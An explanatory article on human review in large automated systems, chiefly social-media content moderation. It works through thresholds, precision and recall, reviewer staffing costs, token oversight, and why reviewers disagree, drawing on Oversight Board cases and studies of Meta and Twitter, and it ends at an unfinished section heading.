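# Human review in large automated systems: why judgment is hard to scale and when oversight becomes token

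## What does human review do in an automated system?

Human review means that a person examines a case that an automated system has decided, flagged or proposed to decide. Social media companies use it for posts that software flags as possibly breaking their rules, and benefit agencies and insurers use it for applications and claims that a program cannot settle alone. Data-labelling firms use it to correct the examples used to train AI models, and software companies use it before accepting machine-written code. Machines handle most of the routine work, and people step in at selected points.

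Lawmakers often require a "human in the loop" when an automated decision looks risky. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define this as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They complain that policymakers rarely specify what that individual should achieve. That goal depends partly on where in the process the person is involved.

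### One post, from score to training data

Content moderation is a well-documented case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published descriptions of its system, and the Oversight Board, an independent body of 21 human-rights experts, examines disputed decisions. One of the Board's earliest cases concerned an Instagram picture made for a breast cancer awareness campaign popular in Brazil. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes the picture as a combination of eight photographs of symptoms, five with visible nipples, with the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top. Meta's rules generally prohibited uncovered female nipples but allowed them for medical and educational purposes.

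A classifier first examines such a post. This is a model that assigns a case to a category or gives it a score, such as the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. The company then compares the score with a threshold, above which the system acts on the case or sends it to a person. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a near-certain violation automatically, while less certain ones go to people in order of priority. A classifier trained to find nudity detected it in the breast cancer picture but missed the heading that made the picture permissible, so the picture was removed automatically.

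If the picture had scored lower, it could have gone into a queue for human review. Meta ranks posts in that queue by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations. Under this ranking, called triage, a post can wait behind more urgent ones. Software also routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. For this picture, that should have meant someone who could read the Portuguese heading. After the Board's decision, Meta kept the same rule but improved its detection of such context. In 30 days of early 2023, the change sent an additional 2,500 pieces of content to human review that the system would previously have removed.

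A user whose post is removed can usually appeal, but a person does not always review the appeal. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board found that both decisions were based on a classifier score, without any human review.

A reviewer's decision can affect posts the reviewer never sees. Reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers, so a moderator is also a data labeller. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already judged, and software applies the earlier judgment to every matching copy. In Colombia, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to such a bank, and the system removed the cartoon across the platform. The Oversight Board counted 215 appeals, of which 98% succeeded.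 These appeals reversed individual removals, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case came to the Board.

Meta (2026) announced in March that, over the next few years, more advanced AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The stages remain, but people would review fewer ordinary posts.

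### The same stages elsewhere

Data labelling follows a similar sequence. A model may propose that a photograph shows a cyclist, a worker confirms or changes the label, a second worker may check the first, and the result goes into a training set. The labeller's job is to produce the label, while the moderator produces one as a by-product of deciding what happens to a post.

An insurer's software can compare a claim with the policy terms, pay the plain cases and pass the doubtful ones to a claims handler. A customer whose claim fails can appeal, and the insurer can use the outcomes to adjust the software. Benefit offices also have to decide which cases need a person. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should alert an official when income records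 conflict with the income an applicant declared. The EDPS warns against assuming that such handovers happen by themselves, because a system may register high uncertainty and carry on unless its designers have built in a mechanism that stops it and calls a person.

In software development, an AI tool proposes a code change, automatic tests run, and a developer approves or rejects the change before it enters the product. A user's later bug report works roughly like an appeal. Many teams have no threshold for human review and require a person to approve every change, so the reviewers' queue grows as fast as the tool writes code.

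### Precision, recall and the threshold

How much work reaches people, and how much of it is worth their time, depends on the system's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the system flags.

A hypothetical platform gets 10 million posts a day, of which 30,000 violate its rules. Its classifier flags 100,000 posts and catches 24,000 of the violations. Precision is 24,000 out of 100,000, or 24%, and recall is 24,000 out of 30,000, or 80%. The other 76,000 flagged posts break no rules, and 6,000 violations stay up unflagged.

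The classifier catches most of the violating posts and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the innocent ones. But there are 9.97 million innocent posts and far fewer violating ones, so its wrong flags still outnumber its correct ones. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The classifier classifies 99.2% of all posts correctly, while a useless program that never flags anything would get 99.7% right.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The table adds two further settings for the same invented platform.

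| Threshold | Posts flagged | Violations caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 15,000 | 75% | 50% |
| Middle (the example above) | 100,000 | 24,000 | 24% | 80% |
| Low | 400,000 | 28,500 | 7% | 95% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches 4,500 more violations and adds 300,000 flags. If people review every flag, the company needs more reviewers, but if the system removes flagged posts automatically, more legitimate posts are removed. Meta made the second kind of choice in 2023, when it temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing several kinds of content originating in Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board accepts that this made Meta less likely to miss violations, but reports that it also led to the removal of a great deal of legitimate content about the conflict.

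A platform can also use two thresholds. Suppose the invented platform automatically removes posts that score above the high threshold and sends those between the middle and high thresholds to reviewers. Reviewers now receive 80,000 posts, of which 9,000, or about one in nine, are violations. The system has already removed most of the clear violations, so reviewers see a mixture of false alarms and difficult cases. It has also removed 5,000 innocent posts that no reviewer will see unless somebody complains.

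### Before the decision, after a complaint, or by sample

Review before a decision lets a person stop an error before it does harm, which is why the EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind. But the reviewer sees only the cases the machine sends. In the running example, a perfect reviewer of all 100,000 flags would clear every wrongly flagged post but would not see any of the 6,000 missed violations.

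Some reviews begin with a complaint from the person affected, who may have information that the classifier and the first reviewer lacked. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of those appealing used a new option to explain themselves, and a third of these said the post was a joke. Such explanations are useful to reviewers, although users have an obvious incentive to offer them. Complaints are also an unrepresentative sample of errors, because many people never appeal and users don't appeal when the system misses their own violations.

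In a sample audit, experts examine a selection of past decisions, estimate how often the system errs and look for the cause. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue for this approach in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff. Griffin and Stallman read this as a duty to supervise the complaint system, which does not require a person to look at every complaint. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they expect that a heavier load would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They argue that a smaller, better-paid group of experts studying representative samples could improve the decisions for everybody.

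The Colombian cartoon supports Griffin and Stallman, since hundreds of individual appeals failed to remove the cause. But an audit does little for someone whose post is already gone, and Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose a whole account. They want those users, with a few exclusions such as spam accounts, to be able to appeal to a human who can communicate with them.

Sampling is also difficult in practice because violations are rare among the posts a classifier doesn't flag. On the invented platform, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain about six violations. To measure recall as well as precision, an auditor must read many harmless posts or find a better way to choose which posts to read.

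### What the person is there for

Catching errors is the obvious reason to involve a person, but there are others. Crootof and colleagues list nine, and they include the disreputable ones. A person may be in the loop:

- to correct the machine, by fixing a factual error, fitting a general rule to an unusual case or counteracting a bias;
- to provide resilience, by taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down;
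- to justify the decision with reasons that the people affected can accept or contest;
- to protect dignity, on the view that a grave decision about someone should involve a fellow human being;
- to bear responsibility, so that there is somebody to hold liable or to blame;
- to "stand in", as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
- to add friction, where machine speed is itself the danger;
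- to keep a job in human hands, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role;
- to act as an interface, helping users to deal with the system.

One reviewer can fill several of these roles at once, and can succeed in one while failing in another, because the roles have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the machine reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame when something goes wrong, needs only to be present. A clerk at a licensing office who can explain the form but can't depart from what the computer permits can serve as an interface but can't correct errors.

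Griffin and Stallman reject some of these purposes for moderation. They see little reason to preserve stressful, badly paid jobs, and they doubt that a quick glance from an overworked moderator serves a user's dignity. They think the purposes that matter are correcting the system, justifying its decisions and making them comprehensible. Someone who thinks people are owed a human decision on principle would disagree, and evidence about error rates would not resolve the disagreement.

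The effect of human review on errors can sometimes be measured. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. Precision, as defined above, was therefore 7% without a reviewer and 56% with one. This was not a controlled experiment, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. If review accounts for the difference, it greatly reduced the share of false accusations but still let many through.

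### Meaningful and token review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues use nearly the same conditions for responsibility. They think it may be fair to hold someone responsible for a decision if that person had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Courts and regulators have their own tests, but these four conditions are enough to follow most of the argument.

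Token review is a formal step that has little or no chance of changing the outcome. A review can be token because the reviewer lacks just one thing, such as relevant knowledge or authority. A moderator with ample time cannot judge a joke in a language she does not read, and a claims handler who spots a mistake can do little if only the software can approve payment. Review by senior people can be token too. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

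It is harder to establish how common token review is. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins. The override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that reviewers change, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine is wrong. A perfect reviewer would override the classifier on 76% of the 100,000 flagged posts in the running example, but on only 5% if the classifier had 95% precision. A reviewer who changes 5% of proposals may therefore be doing the job very well or hardly doing it at all, and finding out which requires an independent check of the cases.

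## Can enough reviewers be hired?

The number of reviewers a system needs depends on how many cases it flags, how long each case takes and how much of the working day a person can spend on cases:

reviewers needed = flagged cases × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

At its middle threshold, the invented platform with 10 million posts a day flags 100,000 of them. If each takes 30 seconds to review, the day's flags take 50,000 minutes. A reviewer with six productive hours left after breaks, training and meetings can work 360 minutes, so the platform needs about 139 reviewers. If each post takes five minutes, perhaps because reviewers must read the conversation around it, the platform needs about 1,389.

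Thirty seconds per post is a realistic pace. It comes to 720 posts in six hours, within the range of 600 to 800 items a day that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) takes from Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020).

The formula gives the number of people at work on a given day. Posts arrive seven days a week and most employees work five, so keeping 139 people on duty requires about 195 employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If the company wants three independent opinions on each post, it must triple the total. It also needs spare capacity, because a team that exactly matches the average load never catches up after a busy day.

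The table applies the formula to the platform's three thresholds, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Threshold | Flags a day | Violations caught | Reviewers at 30 seconds | Reviewers at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 15,000 | 28 | 278 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 24,000 | 139 | 1,389 |
| Low | 400,000 | 28,500 | 556 | 5,556 |

At the middle setting and 30 seconds a post, each reviewer finds about 173 violations a day. Moving to the low setting requires another 417 reviewers, who would spend most of their time clearing harmless posts and together find 4,500 more violations a day, or about 11 each.

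### Why labour grows with volume

A company pays to develop a classifier once, and then each extra post costs only the computing time to score it. With human review, the company must pay for the time a reviewer spends on each post. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends six of every eight paid hours reviewing, a 30-second decision costs about 22 cents and a five-minute decision about $2.22. Better tools and experience can shorten the work, but if the number of flags doubles and nothing else changes, the wage bill doubles too.

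If people had to check all 10 million posts before publication, at 30 seconds each, the hypothetical platform would need almost 13,900 reviewers on duty and pay them about $811 million a year. An essay on scale in Logic magazine calls this kind of advance checking practically impossible for the large platforms.

Hiring reviewers in proportion to cases can still be affordable. If a platform's revenue doubles along with its posts, review takes the same share of revenue as before. Hiring becomes a problem when cases grow without bringing in the money to review them, or grow faster than an organisation can recruit and train people.

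### When the queue exceeds capacity

Suppose the platform has only 100 reviewers on duty. At 30 seconds a post they can handle 72,000 of the 100,000 flags, which leaves 28,000 over every day. After a week the backlog stands at 196,000 posts, nearly three days' work for the whole team. A manager who can't hire has several ways to make the numbers fit:

- Raise the threshold until the system flags only 72,000 posts. Recall then falls to somewhere between 50% and 80%. The backlog disappears from the manager's statistics, because nobody counts violations that the system didn't flag.
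- Cut the time per case. The team could get through every flag at just under 22 seconds each.
- Review a sample. If reviewers take 72,000 flags at random, about 6,700 violations go unexamined. Ranking the cases first would leave fewer.
- Let cases lapse, by closing them unreviewed after a fixed time.

Cutting the time for each review is tempting because the number of completed reviews stays high, but some evidence from patent examination suggests that their quality falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they got for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

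Delay can have much the same effect as letting a case lapse, because a decision does little good once everyone has seen the post. The research programme AlgoSoc reports that some manually handled cases on YouTube in France took more than 100 days.

A company can also automate the decisions. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight very large platforms reported under EU law. The platforms enforced the vast majority automatically, and automation was closely associated with speed.

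A benefits office owes every applicant an answer, so it can't reduce its workload by raising a threshold and ignoring the cases below it. If it has too few officials, applicants wait longer or get a less thorough review.

### Masnick's impossibility claim

Some writers think that large-scale review must fail however many reviewers a company hires. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argued this about content moderation in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019). He claims that moderation at scale is impossible to do well, that it will always frustrate large parts of the population, and that it will never match anyone's idea of the proper level. The name plays on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the unavoidable flaws of voting systems, but Masnick's argument is informal, and he says he won't try to formalise it.

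Masnick gives three reasons. First, people whose posts a platform removes usually think the posts belonged there, so they will object. Second, moderation depends on judgment and context, but a company that makes decisions in bulk has to rely on rules that leave little room for either. When Techdirt asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, they weren't unanimous on any. Third, at this scale, even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of errors. Masnick cites a report that users uploaded 350 million photos a day to Facebook. If the company judged 99.9% of them correctly, it would make 350,000 mistakes a day, and journalists could easily find examples.

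A platform that grows tenfold and keeps the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes, but the chance of a mistake about any particular post is unchanged. Whether the larger platform is worse depends on the standard one chooses. Someone who thinks platforms owe each user a fair chance of a correct decision has no reason to think it worse. The total matters more where a single missed post can do serious harm, for example by inciting an attack.

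Unanimity is also a strict test of agreement. If 100 people each had an independent 95% chance of choosing the majority answer, they would all agree in fewer than 1% of cases. The conference vote shows that specialists can disagree, but not how often two ordinary reviewers would.

Masnick's claim is more modest than its title suggests. He rejects the expectation of near-perfect moderation, which no amount of hiring could meet, but he explicitly denies that companies should give up or that they can't do better. Today's General Counsel's *Is Content Moderation Even Possible?* (2021) quotes a Techdirt post saying that junior moderators often have only a few seconds for a decision, because otherwise the whole process would slow to a crawl. Hiring more reviewers could solve part of that problem by giving each case more time, which matters to Masnick's point about context.

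### When volume outgrows capacity

In *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Hiroki Naito argues that review becomes "nominal", or token in the sense used here, once AI output persistently exceeds what people can examine. He starts from three premises: people or the organisations they run remain legally liable for what an AI system produces, a person can scrutinise only so much in a day, and commercial pressure keeps increasing the output that needs scrutiny.

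*Flow-by-Flow*, his later paper, puts the condition as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time needed to examine one item properly, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must either skip some items or examine each one less thoroughly.

Naito adds that an overloaded organisation may not notice that it is missing more errors. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 contain an error, and its examiners catch 80% of the errors. They find 400 and miss 100. If volume then doubles and hurried examiners catch only 40%, they again find 400 errors, but out of 1,000. The office reports the same number of errors as before, although it now misses 600 instead of 100.

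He then asks how much time hiring can buy. If capacity stays fixed and the workload grows by the same percentage every year, then:

years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

An office with twice the capacity it needs, facing growth of 30% a year, is overloaded after 2.6 years. If it doubles its staff, it gains another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would gain only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original 2.6 years to about five. Naito therefore prefers limits on what enters the queue. His example is the preprint server arXiv, which restricted each author to two submissions a month in 2026.

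These results depend heavily on the assumed growth. If the workload grew by 3% a year, doubling the staff would be enough for about 23 years. Naito himself shows that an organisation never becomes overloaded if its reviewing capacity grows by the same percentage as its workload. He doubts that a trained workforce can grow as fast as AI-assisted output, which seems reasonable for a sudden surge. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 2.7 times as many applications as in the month before, and no office could have trained enough examiners in that time. It is less clear whether such growth will continue for years, and Naito describes his inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

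He also limits the argument to cases that meet four conditions: errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish whether an item is correct, a reviewer or the organisation using the system answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit material, so the volume isn't tied to the number of reviewers. Patent applications, court filings and academic papers meet these conditions, but diagnosis by a hospital's fixed medical staff doesn't, because the hospital controls its caseload.

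Social media meets some of these conditions, since anyone can post and software can't reliably recognise every violation. But the inequality includes only items that need review. Most posts break no rules, and a platform can leave them alone if it has some way to tell which ones need review, whereas a patent office must decide on every application.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested how well Twitter enforced its rules and whether it could have afforded to do better. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. From the original tweets, they drew samples totaling 540,000 in eight languages and, to check for geographic differences, from four countries where English dominates. Three trained native speakers judged each sampled tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, and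 the majority decided its label.

On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. That amounts to about 225,000 new hateful tweets a day, of which about 11,000 were violent.

Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. Only 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. That figure overstates Twitter's enforcement because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Suspensions, which are certainly the company's doing, accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were at most slightly more likely to disappear than others, and the researchers detected no extra effort against violent tweets or those that attracted the most attention. They caution that, because hateful tweets are rare, their tests may have missed smaller differences.

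Twitter was much more active against other violations. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. So the number of tweets did not by itself prevent enforcement. Scams may be easier for software to recognise, since many come from accounts that behave like bots. Tonneau and colleagues found that signs of automation explained only part of the difference, but their data can't fully separate what Twitter found difficult from what it chose not to do.

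These enforcement figures describe Twitter in 2022 and are weak evidence about X today. The five months include the change of ownership, but the researchers attribute most of what they saw to the earlier management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month after the tweets appeared and did not promptly remove even blatant violent hate.

### Poor at deciding, useful for ranking

Tonneau and colleagues used the same labels to test whether software could have done the job without reviewers. They tried widely used hate speech classifiers, including Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for abuse. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The classifiers often mistook ordinary insults for hate speech, as well as tweets that quoted hateful language to discuss it.

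GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released after the tweets appeared, found most of the hate but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. It used a short written definition, without training on the task. The definition included even subtle negativity towards a group, which seems broader than the one the human annotators used, so it may have caused some of the false alarms. Better instructions or a newer model might improve the result.

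The classifiers were much more useful for ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%. At the average rate of hate, 2,900 of every million tweets would be hateful. A reviewer who read only the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 of them, or roughly one in every 22 tweets read, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. That precision is far too low for automatic removal, since 21 of every 22 removed tweets would be innocent, but it gives human reviewers a much better queue than an unsorted one.

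### What would it have cost?

To find out how many reviewers this approach needs, Tonneau and colleagues simulated it. Software ranked the tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and people reviewed as many as they had time for, starting at the top. The staffing calculation is the same as the formula above, with an extra term for the number of people who judge each tweet. The main assumptions were:

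- Each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators judge every tweet.
- The reviewers identify all the hate they see, and the platform acts before it spreads further.
- Likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes stand in for exposure, meaning how many people see a tweet.
- Moderators cost $20 an hour in English, with wages in other languages adjusted for local prices.

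To estimate the effect of the existing workforce, the researchers used the moderator numbers that X reported in October 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. With that staff, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate in the six languages for which X gave numbers. X had cut its workforce since September 2022, so it probably had more moderators on the day of the tweets.

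The effect varies widely by language. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic users would have noticed almost no change. According to the Daily Dot, X's filing listed 20 moderators whose main language was Spanish. Under the simulation's assumptions, about six of them would work on hate speech, and together they could review about 1,650 tweets a day.

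Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Doing the same in all eight languages would have required 21,665 moderator positions and cost about $400 million, or 7.9% of revenue. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three would have reduced the eight-language cost to 2.6% of revenue.

The English figure is so low because most hateful tweets attract little or no early attention. Having reviewers check 80% of hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone saw, would have cost 8.2% of revenue for English and 16.6% for all eight languages. The cost of review therefore depends on whether a platform wants to find every violation or to reduce the number that people see.

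Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines a platform could face. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, well above the 1.3% cost for English. The cost for all eight languages, 7.9%, is also below the UK maximum, though the difference is not statistically significant, and is above the EU's maximum fine of 6%. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of an inherent limit of detection.

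That conclusion is persuasive for English and German but harder to accept for Arabic, which needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for comparable results, partly because the available classifiers were much worse. Better software might have helped more than extra staff in Arabic. Companies can also pay for better software, so this is still partly a question of resources, but relying on hiring alone would be expensive.

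Some of the assumptions favor the proposal. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the three annotators in this study agreed only moderately. The simulation also uses attention in the first ten minutes both to choose tweets for review and to measure how much exposure the review prevents. A real platform can't prevent views that have already happened, so it would have to guess, sometimes wrongly, which tweets will spread later. If moderators were productive for only six hours out of eight, the cost for all eight languages would rise from 7.9% to about 10.5% of revenue.

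Other assumptions make the proposal look more expensive than necessary. Many platforms use one reviewer for most decisions, and moderators may read short tweets faster than 100 an hour. The researchers call their estimate an upper bound for these reasons, but they acknowledge that it leaves out management, training and equipment and covers only wages. The totals give only a rough indication of scale, and they don't include moderating anything other than hate speech, which a platform also has to pay for.

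Even with these reservations, the study counts against the view that large platforms can't hire enough people to make a difference. It doesn't refute Masnick's main claim, because a fifth of the exposure would remain and users would still dispute individual decisions. Nor does it refute Naito's argument, which concerns work such as handling court filings, where every item needs a decision. A platform, by contrast, can leave a hateful tweet with no readers at the bottom of the queue.

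### Reviewers who can read the post

The staffing formula applies to each language separately. A platform with 50 spare English-speaking moderators can't use them to shorten a long queue in Greek. Small languages are also expensive to cover at all hours, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees on 40-hour weeks, even if only a few cases arrive each night.

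*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the moderator numbers that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn reported under the EU's Digital Services Act between 2023 and 2024. For YouTube and X, it also estimates how much content users post in each language, to compare staff with workload.

YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly all of the EU's official languages, but the other platforms had large gaps. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it reported no moderator for the national language, compared with about 8 million for LinkedIn and about 7 million for Snapchat.

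A platform can have moderators for a language and still have too few. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. X's first report listed two moderators for Italian, according to The Daily Dot. The Media Leader reports that, relative to the amount of content, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and for Spanish. On YouTube, the average for these three languages was 55%. YouTube had proportionally more moderators for most other European languages than for English, so not every platform favored English.

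Having the same number of moderators per post in every language would not necessarily be fair or efficient. A small language needs a minimum team even if people post little in it, and some languages may have more harmful content or worse classifiers. The need for a minimum team may explain why Bulgarian has relatively many moderators per post, but it can't explain the figures for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which hundreds of millions of people speak.

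DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that Meta and TikTok also rely on moderators outside the EU for widely spoken languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese, so their European figures understate the staff available. This affects the figures less for languages such as Bulgarian and Greek, which few people outside Europe speak. *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs*, by INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, found that capacity in smaller languages was still limited in reports published between December 2024 and April 2025. Some platforms were already replacing reviewers with software during that period.

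## Why do trained reviewers disagree about the same case?

Even when a platform has enough reviewers who read the right language, they can reach opposite decisions on the same post. In May 2023, a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament in Urdu. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". The outlet repeated the line in its caption.

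Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the post 45 times. Human reviewers checked two of those flags. One found no violation, and the other decided the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an additional review, so the post stayed up until Meta's policy and subject experts could examine it. They found that it broke no rule. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which agreed with the experts in April 2024.

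### What extra time and context added

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each post would see a twentieth of the video. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) considers the whole speech. The politician compared the hangings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding. He named no individual targets and included himself among the officials who would have to be sacrificed. Experts on Pakistan told the Board that politicians there often use violent exaggeration, and that this one was known as a moderate and had condemned violence against civilians. The Board concluded that he was demanding accountability, not threatening anyone.

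There was also a simpler reason to leave the post up. Meta allows people to share threats to inform others about them, as a news outlet does, and a reviewer can apply that exception without working out what the politician meant. The Board values the exception because it protects news reports when hurried reviewers can't tell a metaphor from a threat.

The Board's decision came almost eleven months after the post. The Board had sent Meta 18 written questions and consulted outside researchers and linguists. It stressed the importance of political speech before an election, but Pakistan had voted by then. The delay did little harm because the post had stayed up, but no platform could examine 100,000 flags a day this way.

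### Slips, missing context and unclear rules

The two original reviewers could have disagreed for several reasons. One may have carelessly missed that a news outlet had posted the video. One may have lacked context because they watched less of the speech or knew less about Pakistani politics. Or both may have understood the speech but interpreted the rule differently. The Board complained that Meta's policy did not specify how to distinguish figurative threats from credible ones.

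Careless mistakes become rarer with training, rest and second opinions. These do much less for a reviewer who lacks a necessary fact. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed a Swahili-language researcher who recalled that people used the word *madoadoa*, "spots", to spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election. By the 2022 election, they were using the title of a popular song, *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do". Three attentive reviewers who don't know about the new usage will all see a harmless lyric. They need someone who follows Kenyan politics. A UN expert on freedom of expression has recommended involving cultural and linguistic experts in every market, as Vargas Penagos (2025) notes in *Platforms on the hook?*

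When a rule has more than one reasonable reading, training alone can't settle which one reviewers should use. Someone with authority has to choose a reading before reviewers can be taught to apply it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for data labelling. It attributes differences between labels to simple mistakes, ambiguous items and divergent interpretations, and proposes a statistical method for separating them. Counting disagreements doesn't separate these sources, and it can make reviewers look more consistent than they are.

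### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 1,000 posts and each remove 100 of them. They agree on 90% of the posts:

| | Second reviewer removes | Second reviewer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer removes** | 50 | 50 |
| **First reviewer keeps** | 50 | 850 |

Most of the agreement between the two reviewers is on posts that neither would remove. Of the 100 posts that the first reviewer removes, the second would keep half. Whether a post at risk of removal stays up therefore depends heavily on which reviewer sees it.

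Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers each removed 10% of posts at random, they would both remove 1% (10% × 10%) and both keep 81% (90% × 90%), so they would agree on 82%. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reviewer had removed half of the posts and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

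Kappa can also look very low when a category is rare. Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter study used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two reviewers. Raw agreement on whether a tweet was a scam exceeded 97%, but the average kappa across languages was only 0.25. Raw agreement on adult content also exceeded 97%, and kappa was 0.71. The researchers explain that scams are both rare and harder to label consistently. For the main choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50.

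Kappa is best reported with the raw percentage of agreement and the frequency of each decision. None of these figures shows who is right, since two reviewers who always make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

### What a majority vote can fix

Many labelling projects ask three people to judge each item and keep the majority answer. This works well against careless mistakes that reviewers make independently. If each reviewer makes such a mistake on 10% of cases, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%.

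Majority voting corrects occasional slips, but it makes errors more likely when most reviewers share a misunderstanding. If nine reviewers in ten misunderstand an exception, a single reviewer chosen at random has a 10% chance of correctly deciding a case that involves it, and a majority of three has only a 2.8% chance.

Something like this may have happened to a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India. Facebook removed its report about the Taliban, and when the newspaper appealed, a second reviewer also found a violation. The post then entered a queue for possible mistakes, which had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers available, and nobody reviewed it. After the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta acknowledged that its rules allow reporting on terrorist organisations. Meta told the Board that it could not explain why both reviewers had erred, and that moderators don't have to record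 their reasons beyond classifying the violation. A third reviewer might easily have made the same decision. The Board recommended that Meta measure how accurately reviewers apply the reporting exception and find the cause of the errors.

Voting is no better at settling what an ambiguous rule means. If 60% of reviewers favour one reading, a panel of three will follow it about 65% of the time, so a different panel could easily reverse the decision. A panel of 101 would follow it about 98% of the time, which is far more consistent, but the vote would only show which reading is more popular.

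### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

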